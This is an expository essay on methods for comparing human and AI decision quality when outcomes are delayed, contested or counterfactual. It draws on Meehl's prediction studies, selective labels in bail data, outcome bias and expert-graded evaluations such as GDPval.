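# Comparing human and AI decision quality when outcomes are delayed, ambiguous or counterfactual

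## What a fair comparison of human and AI decisions requires

Researchers have compared human judgment with formulas since the 1920s, nearly always by applying both to the same cases and checking which makes fewer errors against the recorded outcomes. This method works well for parole, college grades and medical diagnosis, where an institution records a result for every case. It works badly for strategy, research and policy design, where results may take years to arrive, people disagree about what would count as success, and nobody sees how the rejected plan would have turned out. Organisations still have to decide how much of that work to give to AI systems, and any claim that an AI system decides better than the staff relies on a comparison, even if nobody states it.

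In an invented case, a health ministry has money for one of two ten-year prevention programmes. Programme A would offer blood-pressure screening to every adult in the country, and Programme B would spend the same money on clinics in the poorest districts. The ministry's staff prefer A, an AI system prefers B, and the minister funds A. One party in parliament will judge the result by lives saved, the other by whether the health gap between rich and poor districts has narrowed. Did the staff or the AI system give the better advice?

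### Meehl's design

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set the pattern for such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical prediction" to mean any informal judgment by a specialist, and "statistical prediction" to mean one produced by a rule that a clerk could apply, such as an equation or a table of past rates.

The psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared counsellors' predictions of college grades with those of an equation, for 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of the study. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation that Sarbin had taken from an earlier class. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, saw the same two numbers along with personality and interest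 tests, an eight-page form and an interviewer's notes, and then met the student in person. For men, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.35 with first-quarter grades and the clerk's 0.45; for women, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.70 (1 would be a perfect match). Meehl saw no significant difference, but Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later called the gap for men significant. On either reading, the interview and the extra tests gave the counsellors no measurable advantage.

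This comparison is fair because it meets three conditions, each of which prevents a particular error. Both sides judged every student, the counsellors had all the information the clerk had, and the grades came from the students' courses rather than from either judge.

If humans and an AI system decide different cases, one side can look better because its cases were easier. In a 1928 study of parole in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted favourable factors in each man's record and compared the result with the forecasts of prison psychiatrists. In Meehl's figures, the psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time when they predicted success, against 76 per cent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the count. But the psychiatrists could call a man "doubtful" and the count had no such category,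 so an unknown number of hard cases were left out of the psychiatrists' score. An AI system that answers only when it is confident would have the same advantage over staff who must decide every case.

When one side has more information, the comparison is still useful if that side loses, because extra information cannot explain the loss. If it wins, nobody can tell whether the reason was better judgment or the extra information. Grove and Meehl therefore kept studies in which the clinician knew more than the formula, and dropped those in which each side knew something the other did not. The ministry's case is of the second kind. Its staff know which regional health boards will stall, while the AI system has taken in far more of the research literature than any staff member could.

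The last condition is an independent record of the result. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, the psychiatric staff forecast each patient's recovery, and a staff meeting later judged how well each patient had recovered. Grove and Meehl infer that this biased the judgements of recovery in the staff's favour. Even so, a 30-item scale was correct for about 90 per cent of the 56 patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists were correct for about 52 per cent. If the psychiatrists had done better than the scale, the result would not have been usable evidence that they were better forecasters. A ministry would have the same problem if it let the designers of programme A write the programme's final evaluation.

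*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the largest summary of studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. It covers 136 studies, in which formulas were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians. In the main analysis, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the clinician was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. Under other methods of analysis, the formula was clearly more accurate in as few as a third of the studies.

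That is strong evidence about questions with recorded outcomes. Meehl noted that nearly all of the 16 to 20 studies he reviewed predicted success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. The later studies cover a wider range of questions, including whether firms go bankrupt, but each had a recorded outcome against which to score both sides.

### The comparison as a difference in losses

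Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, writes Meehl's contest as an average score over a set of individuals. The gap between two judges is then a difference between two averages:

D = (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(hᵢ, yᵢ) − L(mᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of cases, hᵢ the human's prediction in case i, mᵢ the machine's, yᵢ the actual outcome, and L the loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. If D is above zero, the human did worse. Both predictions can be scored against the same yᵢ, because a prediction that no one acts on doesn't change the student's grades.

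A decision, unlike a prediction in a drawer, changes what happens. Write Yᵢ(a) for the result in case i if someone carries out option a, and ℓ for the loss that goes with a result. The comparison becomes:

D = (1/N) Σᵢ [ ℓ(Yᵢ(hᵢ)) − ℓ(Yᵢ(mᵢ)) ]

When the two judges choose the same option, the bracket is zero, so the sum compares them only on cases where they disagree. In each of those cases, only one of the two options is carried out. For the ministry, N is 1 and the expression reduces to ℓ(Y(A)) − ℓ(Y(B)). To calculate this, the ministry needs the result under A, the result under B, and an agreed way to turn results into losses, and it has none of these on the day it signs the budget.

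### Delay, ambiguity and the unobserved alternative

Y(A) is missing only for a time. Sarbin had his grades after one quarter, but the ministry will wait ten years for its death rates. By then, the officials who recommended A will have changed jobs and nobody will be using the AI system that recommended B, so the verdict would concern two advisers nobody is choosing between any more. Delay also keeps the number of cases small. An office that starts one such programme a year will have no finished cases for the first ten years.

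The problem with ℓ is different because waiting does not solve it. Suppose the ministry knew both results in year ten, although this is impossible. A saved 900 more lives than B would have, and B would have narrowed the gap in life expectancy by half a year more than A did. The party that judges by lives saved says the staff were right, and the party that judges by the gap says the AI system was. They already agree on every figure, so more data will not resolve their disagreement. They lack a shared criterion, the definition of success that the recorded result is meant to capture.

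The choice of criterion largely determines who wins the comparison. Recht calls this effect metrical determinism. Once the judges of a contest fix a score and agree to average it, the best procedure follows from the score. On his account, statistical rules beat clinicians in Meehl's contests almost by definition, because the prediction with the best average score is always some function of the rates among similar cases. That goes a little too far, because the guarantee covers only the best possible rule, worked out with all the results known. Burgess and Sarbin had to use rules built from older data or expert opinion, and those could have lost. Still, anyone who chooses the ministry's criterion after reading the two recommendations can decide which one wins.

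The minister funded A, so programme B's clinics will never open and its outcome, Y(B), will never be observed. Neither waiting longer nor an agreement between the parties can change that. The same problem affects the evaluation of A. The ministry can count deaths under A, but "lives saved" is the difference between those deaths and the deaths there would have been without A, which nobody can count. Parole records also lack outcomes, a problem statisticians call selective labels, because a prisoner whom the board refuses to release has no chance to break parole.

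The ministry faces all of these gaps at once, but a task can have one without the others. For example, a bypass operation succeeds or fails within days and everyone agrees on the result, but the surgeon never learns how the patient would have done without it.

### What makes a task open-ended

*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by the research organisation Ought, classes a task as open-ended if defining success is part of the job, and as closed if it isn't. Raising a company's revenue is closed, because anyone can look up whether revenue rose. Raising the value that the company creates for society is open-ended. Persuading Bob to buy a book is closed, but finding a book that will help him is open-ended.

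Open-ended tasks also require someone to come up with the options, a step that the ministry's choice between A and B partly hides. By the time the staff and the AI system disagree about the two programmes, someone has already written both, and that took much of the skill. A system might choose well between them but fail to propose a tobacco tax that would do more than either, and a comparison limited to A and B would not detect that failure.

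On Recht's reading, Meehl claimed that statistics were superior only on questions with a short list of possible answers, and thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended ones. This is weak support for human judgment, though its defenders sometimes take comfort from it, because Meehl was limiting his claim to what his evidence covered. He had no studies in which clinicians outperformed any alternative at open-ended work, since there were no recorded results to compare.

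### Good decisions and good outcomes

Ought concludes that when the results of work are slow and hard to interpret, the person asking a question has to evaluate the process behind an answer and the arguments for and against it. That means judging decision quality, which is how good a choice was given what the decision-maker could know at the time. A sound choice can still end badly through bad luck. Most people accept the distinction between decision quality and outcome in principle but fail to apply it.

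Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found in five experiments that people rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 per cent of those who have it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the man lived and −0.05 when they read that he died. When the experimenters asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count, seven said no. Four of the eight were sure that they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

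Twenty subjects is very few, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a preregistered 2023 replication with 692 online participants, reached the conclusion in its title.

Two of the later experiments come closer to the ministry's problem. In one, people chose between gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so that Baron and Hershey could tell the raters what the rejected gamble would have paid. In medicine, the result of the rejected option is usually unknown. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters scored the decision about 10 points higher when the chosen gamble turned out well and about 5 points higher when the rejected one turned out badly. So even if the ministry could learn how B would have gone, that knowledge would bias people's view of the staff's reasoning as well as inform it.

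In the other experiment, students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose card decks for both of them, where a red card won each of them $20. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck, which is half red. Switching was sensible after a loss but a mistake after a win, because drawing a red card is evidence that the unknown deck holds many of them. The classmate who lost had therefore made the better decision. Yet of the 29 students who saw the classmate win, 13 became more willing to hand over later choices and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who saw the classmate lose, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

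Outcomes still have two proper uses as evidence, according to Baron and Hershey. They hint at what the decision-maker knew when the judge cannot find out directly, and over many similar decisions they show whether the estimated probabilities were right. It is easy to underestimate how many decisions the second use requires. Suppose one adviser's choice beats the other's 60 per cent of the time. Judging by a single decision would favour the wrong adviser 40 per cent of the time, even if both outcomes were known. After 25 independent decisions, which is more than the number of comparable ten-year programmes any ministry launches, the better adviser would still be behind about 15 per cent of the time.

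### Reliability, validity and the Brier score

Evaluators who cannot use the outcome need a substitute measure, which may lack reliability or validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent ratings of the same work agree. Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what it is supposed to measure. If five experts each give programme A eight out of ten, their ratings are reliable, but they are not valid if all five were responding to how polished the prose was.

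Predictions can lack both validity and agreement between judges. Pollock quotes Meehl on skilled case readers who tried to predict from a first interview how each case would later progress. Their overall predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. But the same readers rated narrower features of each interview consistently enough that a crude formula adding up the ratings correlated 0.52 with the later result in a fresh sample of 47 cases, so they could identify relevant features but combined them poorly.

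The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the staff give a 70 per cent chance that deaths from stroke will fall by a tenth under A, their score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if that happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

Forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an event happens in a share q of similar cases. A forecaster who always says p then averages q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so moving p away from q in either direction makes the average score worse. But a forecast can be scored only once y is known. The staff's forecast about A will be scored in year ten. The AI system also gave a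 probability, for what B would do to the same death rate if the ministry funded it, and that forecast can never be scored because its y will never be observed.

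## When only one of the two choices was carried out

A judge who sets bail decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge releases him, the court learns whether he reoffends before the trial. If the judge detains him, nobody learns what he would have done at home. Bail records therefore have selective labels, just as parole records do. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve. Judges make millions of bail decisions a year, all with the same two options, so the statistical remedies are more likely to work for bail than for almost any other kind of decision.

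### A bail court with 150 missing outcomes

Suppose the judges of a court handle 1,000 defendants. They release 700, and 70 of those reoffend, a rate of 10 per cent. Researchers then run an algorithm on the same 1,000 files and have it pick 700 people to release.

| | Judges released | Judges detained |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would release | 550 (44 reoffended) | 150 (unknown) |
| Algorithm would detain | 150 (26 reoffended) | 150 (unknown) |

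Of the 150 people whom the judges detained and the algorithm would release, an unknown number, k, would have reoffended if released. The algorithm's reoffending rate is therefore (44 + k)/700, which ranges from 6.3 per cent if k is 0 to 27.7 per cent if k is 150. The judges' rate of 10 per cent falls within that range, so nobody can tell from these records whether the judges or the algorithm chose better.

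The judges and the algorithm would release the same 550 people, so the comparison depends on the others. The judges released 150 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and 26 of them reoffended. The algorithm does better only if k is below 26, or fewer than about 17 per cent of the 150 people only it would release. Statisticians call this partial identification, because the data fix a range for a quantity and more data of the same kind would not reduce it to one value. A court with a million defendants and the same proportions would have the same range, 6.3 to 27.7 per cent.

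Of the 550 people on both lists, 8 per cent reoffended, but it would be a mistake to assume the same rate for the missing 150 and conclude that the algorithm did better than the judges. The judges jailed those 150 and released the 550, perhaps for good reasons. For example, one man may have threatened a witness in the courtroom, while the algorithm was given only his clean record. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the same mistake in the training of algorithms. A model fitted to released defendants estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the risk among people with record X whom a judge released, but the court needs P(Y = 1 | X), the risk among everyone with that record.

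Even the true value of k would not show that the judges had misjudged the risks. UChicago Crime Lab (2024), a report on whether New York City judges mispredict who will fail to appear in court, counts a release decision as a prediction mistake only if a wrong estimate of the risk drove it. A judge may be more lenient towards younger defendants or those with unusual family circumstances, and the records don't show these preferences. A judge who knowingly releases a risky 19-year-old will therefore appear to have underestimated the risk.

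### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign defendants to judges roughly at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore receive similar caseloads, and a lenient judge would have released some of the people a strict judge jails. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this difference in a method called contraction.

In an invented example, a lenient judge receives 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 108 reoffend. A strict judge receives 1,000 similar cases and releases 700, of whom 70 reoffend. Researchers rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the algorithm's risk score and remove the 200 riskiest. That leaves 700 people, as many as the strict judge released, and the court knows whether each of them reoffended. If 50 of the 200 removed had reoffended, 58 of the remaining 700 did, so the algorithm's reoffending rate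 is 8.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the strict judge.

Nobody had to guess an outcome, but the lenient judge's other 100 defendants stayed in jail. The test therefore scores the algorithm together with 100 detentions by a human, who may have known things that were not in the file. Working alone, the algorithm might have released 40 of those 100 and detained 40 others, 8 of whom had reoffended. The reoffending rate among the people it released would then be between 7.1 and 12.9 per cent. This range is about a quarter as wide as the one in the first court, but it still includes the strict judge's 10 per cent. The more people the most lenient judge releases, the fewer outcomes are missing. Contraction cannot test an algorithm that would release more people than that judge did.

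*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with real bail judges, using the near-random assignment of cases among other strategies. In one policy simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink too. These last two results matter because the judges may have cared more about violence or racial inequity than about the total number of crimes. The percentages are upper figures from a simulation, and no judge released anyone on the algorithm's advice. Still, the study is good evidence that researchers can compare humans and algorithms despite selective labels when they have many cases and judges whose decisions differ.

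Could the differences between judges reveal the missing risk exactly? Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the decision but has no other link to the outcome. Judges must differ in how often they release similar defendants. The assignment must be unrelated to anything about the defendant that the file leaves out, and it may affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to release. Every kind of defendant must also have some chance of release. Write D = 1 for release, Y = 1 for reoffending and Z for the judge. With one more condition, the risk among people with record x is:

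P(Y = 1 | x) = Cov(DY, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x)

With two judges and equal caseloads, the formula is the number of extra reoffenders divided by the number of extra releases. If all the defendants in the example had the same record, it would give (108 − 70)/(900 − 700), or 19 per cent. But the formula treats 19 per cent as the risk for all 1,000 defendants, not just for the 200 extra people whom the lenient judge released, which implies 190 reoffenders. His 900 releases account for 108 of them, so 82 of the 100 people he jailed would also have to reoffend if released, which is possible but has not been observed.

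This inference relies on the extra condition that, among people with the same record, the judge's effect on the chance of release is uncorrelated with the risk of reoffending. Real judges probably violate this condition, because a judge's leniency matters most in borderline cases and hardly at all for someone whom every judge would jail. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong and derive ranges of possible answers for when those conditions fail.

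The subtraction creates another problem if judges interpret evidence differently. A judge who releases more people overall may still jail drunk drivers whom a stricter colleague would release. The 200 extra releases are then a net figure that doesn't correspond to any actual group of defendants. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, a 2026 paper, analyses how such differences violate average monotonicity, which roughly requires that judges who are more lenient overall also tend to be more lenient toward each defendant.

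### Letting released defendants stand in for detained ones

If all the judges are equally strict, researchers can still use released defendants to represent detained ones with the same record. The standard method is inverse-probability weighting. Each released defendant i receives the weight

wᵢ = 1 / P(dᵢ = 1 | xᵢ)

where dᵢ is 1 if the judges released him and xᵢ is his record. If judges release half of the people with a certain record, each of those released counts twice, once for himself and once for someone like him in jail. The estimate of the algorithm's reoffending rate in the first court is then (1/700) Σ wᵢyᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the person reoffended and the sum runs over the 550 released people on the algorithm's list.

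Suppose the algorithm's list of 700 consists of 500 people with no earlier arrest and 200 people with one. The judges released 450 of the 500, and 27 reoffended. They released 100 of the 200, and 17 reoffended. Weighting divides each count of reoffenders by its group's release rate, which gives 27/0.9 = 30 and 17/0.5 = 34. The total is 64 reoffenders, or 9.1 per cent, so k is 20 and the algorithm does slightly better than the judges.

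This works only if, among people with the same record, those in jail resemble those released in everything relevant to reoffending. If the judges jailed the more dangerous half of the people with an earlier arrest, perhaps 25 of those 100 would have reoffended instead of 17. Then k is 28 and the judges did better, so a difference of eight unobserved cases is enough to reverse the result.

The method also requires positivity, which means that people with every kind of record have some chance of release. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that defendants in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release if arrested for murder or for allegedly violating a domestic violence protective order. Anyone who is ineligible has zero chance of release, so their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. Very small chances are also a problem. If judges release one in 200 people with a certain record, that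 person's behaviour determines the estimate for all 200. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because the people whom experts find easiest to classify as high-risk are the ones whose outcomes never appear.

### Bounds when the judge knows more than the file

Researchers who suspect that judges use unrecorded information can calculate how much difference it would have to make for the judges to match the algorithm. The weighted estimate of k = 20 assumed that jailed people were as likely to reoffend as released people with the same record. If they were 1.3 times as likely, k would be 26 and the judges and the algorithm would tie. Assuming only that the ratio is between 0.5 and 2 gives a k between 10 and 40, and a rate for the algorithm between 7.7 and 12 per cent. That range is far narrower than 6.3 to 27.7 per cent, but it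 still includes the judges' 10 per cent.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, credit Rambachan and colleagues with a general framework for bounding an algorithm's performance under alternative restrictions on how people selected the cases. The bounds are only as credible as the restriction, which has to come from outside the data. A researcher who thinks that judges learn a lot in the courtroom will choose a wider ratio than one who thinks they learn little, and the two may reach different conclusions from the same records.

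Two algorithms can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. Suppose a second algorithm would release the same 150 detained people as the first, plus 550 people who were in fact released, of whom 40 reoffended. Its rate lies between 5.7 and 27.1 per cent, almost the same range as the first algorithm's. But k, the number of the 150 who would have reoffended, is the same for both, so the second algorithm's releases include four fewer reoffenders for any value of k.

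Liu and colleagues use this principle to study a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They measure each algorithm's error for each of two groups and the difference in how it treats them. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other is at least as good on all three measures and better on one. They can test whether any way of filling in the missing outcomes would put an existing algorithm on the frontier, without assuming anything about why those outcomes are missing. If none would, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, however the missing outcomes are filled in. This result applies when accuracy means the share of correct classifications and fairness means that both groups receive each decision at similar rates. To locate the frontier exactly, they need the same two assumptions as inverse-probability weighting.

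The paper is a preliminary draft whose applications to real data are still in development, so it does not yet show how often such a verdict can be reached from real records. It also compares algorithms with one another, and comparing an algorithm with judges is harder. The judges released none of the 150 people, so k affects the algorithm's score but not theirs.

### Filling the gaps with expert opinion

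Where positivity fails, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting the experts if they agree with one another. They first fit a model of the experts' decisions, which is possible because every case has a decision even if it has no outcome. They then select the cases where, according to the model, an expert has less than a 5 per cent chance of making the decision that reveals the outcome. For those cases they record the experts' prediction as if it were the outcome, and they can weight the remaining cases as before.

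The researchers tried this on 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from the home within 730 days, which the records show only for investigated calls. Filling the gaps did not change overall accuracy, probably because the workers' dismissals were rarely predictable enough for the method to use. It helped a great deal in a partly simulated version of the data, but there the researchers had set the outcome to "no removal" for every call the simulated workers dismissed, which guaranteed that those dismissals were correct.

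De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, extended the method to records in which only one expert assessed each case. They also used it to correct for the use of removal from the family as a measure of risk, since a child can be at risk without needing to be removed. In the hotline data, they found high-risk cases that call workers had recognised but a model trained to predict removals had missed. They warn that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a bias, and that observed data alone cannot rule this out.

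This risk is acceptable when building a tool, but it invalidates a comparison between the tool and the experts. If the bail judges all agreed on the 150 detained people and the researchers recorded the judges' prediction as the outcome, k would be 150. The algorithm would score 27.7 per cent, the worst possible figure, because it disagreed with the judges.

Having independent experts estimate the missing outcomes makes the procedure less circular. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, the records do not show whether they could have recovered. Doctors withdrew treatment in 867 of these cases, and organ failure or another arrest intervened in the other 562. A model trained to count these patients as unable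 to recover would mostly learn when doctors stop treatment. Instead, three to five experts read a summary of each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, ranging from no chance to more likely than not.

Shen and colleagues then trained neural networks that gave these guesses more or less influence. The table shows three of these networks. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who recovered than to one who did not. The last column is the average distance between the model's probability and the experts' mean guess.

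| Influence of expert guesses | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models are equally good by AUROC, but the third has a very poor Brier score. Of the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, 68 per cent recovered, so a model that gave everyone a 68 per cent chance of recovery would have a Brier score of about 0.22. The first model gives the other 1,429 patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. There is reason to doubt these estimates, since the model learned from a group in which most people recovered.

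The experts may also be wrong. They may share the pessimism that led other doctors to withdraw treatment, and no one can check their guesses because the patients died. Shen and colleagues therefore warn that agreement with the guesses does not mean that a model's estimates match the true chances. Their data also come from a single centre, so the pattern may partly reflect local practice. A hospital choosing between these models would first have to decide how far it trusts the experts' guesses, and that decision could change which model ranks best.

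### Why one-off strategy is out of reach

Except for expert guesses, all these methods estimate a missing outcome from similar cases. The health ministry that chose a national screening programme over clinics in poor districts provides only one case. To compare lenient and strict decision-makers, researchers would need dozens of ministries that received the same problem at random, some inclined towards screening and others towards clinics. Inverse-probability weighting requires the probability that a ministry in this position funds the clinics, which researchers cannot estimate from a single decision. They could pool the decision with other countries' prevention programmes, but those countries differ in wealth, disease and politics. The more broadly researchers define a similar case, the less believable it is that one programme can stand in for another.

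Bounds remain valid for a single case, but they are too wide to help. In the bail court, 550 of the algorithm's 700 outcomes were on record, and each of the other 150 could only be 0 or 1. For the ministry, the whole result of the clinics is missing, and it could be anything from no lives saved to every death that such clinics might prevent.

Bail judges also all choose between the same two options. An AI system can propose a new option, and more original proposals are less likely to have a record. For example, a system that advises the ministry might propose a tobacco tax that nobody in the government had considered. The chance that the ministry would have adopted it was about zero, so positivity fails completely.

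Some research and policy work comes in large batches. For example, a research funder might receive 2,000 applications a year and assign them at random to panels, some more generous than others. It could use the differences between panels to test whether an AI system selects better projects. The funder would still have to decide what counts as a successful project and wait for the results, and the test would cover only the choice among applications that other people had written.

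The ministry could still ask outside experts to estimate what the clinics would have achieved. Experts on cardiac arrest can draw on many patients who did receive continued treatment, but nobody on the ministry's panel will have seen these clinics run for ten years in this country.

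## Expert ratings of plans, analyses and research

Years before either plan could show results, the health ministry could give the staff's case for screening and the AI system's case for clinics to experts who worked on neither, and ask which is better. Universities and research funders judge most open-ended work this way, and AI developers use the method for tasks without an answer key. Unlike the cardiac-arrest specialists, these experts don't have to guess at an outcome nobody saw, because they can read the work they are judging. But their preference for one document doesn't establish which plan the ministry should fund.

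### Blind comparison in 44 occupations

In the usual procedure, a person and an AI system do the same assignment, and someone removes the names from the results. Other experts then either score each result against a rubric (a list of requirements with points attached) or pick the better of the two. The organisers average the scores or count the wins.

OpenAI applied this procedure to professional work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The test covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, usually with files attached, and the deliverable the professional produced, such as a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

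For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's deliverable with those of seven AI models. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The best model in this 2025 evaluation, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6 per cent of them. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that a later model, GPT-5.2, had won or tied in 70.9 per cent, again with human graders.

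GDPval largely meets two of Meehl's conditions, since the models and professionals did the same tasks from the same request and files, although the professionals also knew the job the task came from. It uses graders' preferences instead of an independent record of results.

Most of the tasks are also less open-ended than the ministry's. Graders considered 89 per cent of them well specified, so somebody had already worked out what the client needed. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by cutting the prompts to 42 per cent of their length on average, removing details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Professionals weren't given the shortened prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have coped better. The models' win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer,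 and a ten-year health programme takes far longer to design than most GDPval tasks.

A win rate counts every loss equally, however bad the work was. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29 per cent as bad or worse, including about 3 per cent as catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. An organisation deciding what to delegate might care more about these catastrophic failures than about the win rate.

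In another 23 per cent of the ratings, the additional experts thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's and that the original grader had been wrong.

### How much graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues measure this disagreement directly. A grader's verdict H counts as 1 for the AI system, 0 for the professional and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

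averaged over all pairs of graders who judged the same deliverable. It came to 70.8 per cent. Two graders tossing coins would agree 50 per cent of the time.

Nobody can tell from a 71 per cent agreement rate alone which of two explanations is closer to the truth. In the first, one deliverable really is better in every comparison, and each grader independently identifies it about 82 per cent of the time. Two graders would then agree in 0.823² + 0.177², or 71 per cent, of cases, and a majority of three would be right 92 per cent of the time. In the second, the graders see an obvious winner in only 42 per cent of comparisons and guess in the rest. They would again agree 71 per cent of the time (0.42 + 0.58/2), but adding graders would not help with the comparisons where they guess, because neither deliverable would be better.

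Random errors by graders also make the two sides look more alike than they are. Suppose an AI system's work is better on 20 per cent of tasks. Graders who are right 82 per cent of the time would prefer it in 31 per cent of comparisons (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18), and graders choosing at random would prefer it in 50 per cent. A result near parity with experts may therefore partly reflect unreliable grading. This is less of a concern for GDPval, because its graders agreed more about the weaker models and GPT-4o won only 12.5 per cent of the time, a rate too low for careless grading to have produced.

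Research is harder to grade than office work. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice measured how often two separate committees disagree about the same submissions. In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 submissions, or 26 per cent. At that year's acceptance rate, committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. In a larger experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23 per cent. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, conclude that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviews again. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a paper written by an AI system is better than a rejected one by a human.

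Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They attribute half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective differences between reviewers. The scores correlated with later citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones, so Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are only a proxy for a paper's value, but this result suggests that reviewers would have the most trouble comparing human and AI work when both are strong.

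Low reliability puts a ceiling on validity. If graders share a fraction r of the variance in a single rating, that rating cannot correlate more than √r with anything else, including true quality. With r at 0.5, the ceiling is 0.71. Averaging k independent graders raises the reliability to

rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

so three graders reach 0.75, with a ceiling of 0.87. The ceiling only rules out a high validity and never guarantees one.

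GDPval averages over 220 tasks, so much of the random error cancels out, but the ministry has only one pair of plans. If the plans were equally good and five graders guessed, the panel would still split four to one or five to zero 37.5 per cent of the time, and the minister would probably take either result as a clear verdict.

### Who sets the weights

Graders can also disagree without anyone making an error. Suppose a government wants a development plan for a poor region, and its rubric asks for a score from 0 to 10 on growth and another on equity. All the graders agree that an AI system's plan deserves 8 for growth and 4 for equity, and that the human plan deserves 6 and 7. If growth has weight w and equity has the rest, the totals are:

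AI plan: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

Human plan: 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w

The AI plan wins only if 4 + 4w is greater than 7 − w, so growth must have more than 60 per cent of the weight. The human plan wins by 6.5 to 6 with equal weights, but the AI plan wins by 6.8 to 6.3 if growth gets 70 per cent, with the same grader scores. Whoever wrote the rubric therefore chose the winner, perhaps without knowing it. Recht makes a similar point about anyone who picks the metric for a prediction contest.

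Letting each grader choose the weights doesn't solve the problem. If half of them put 70 per cent on growth and the other half put 40 per cent, a vote ends in a tie, but the human plan wins by 6.45 to 6.2 when their scores are averaged.

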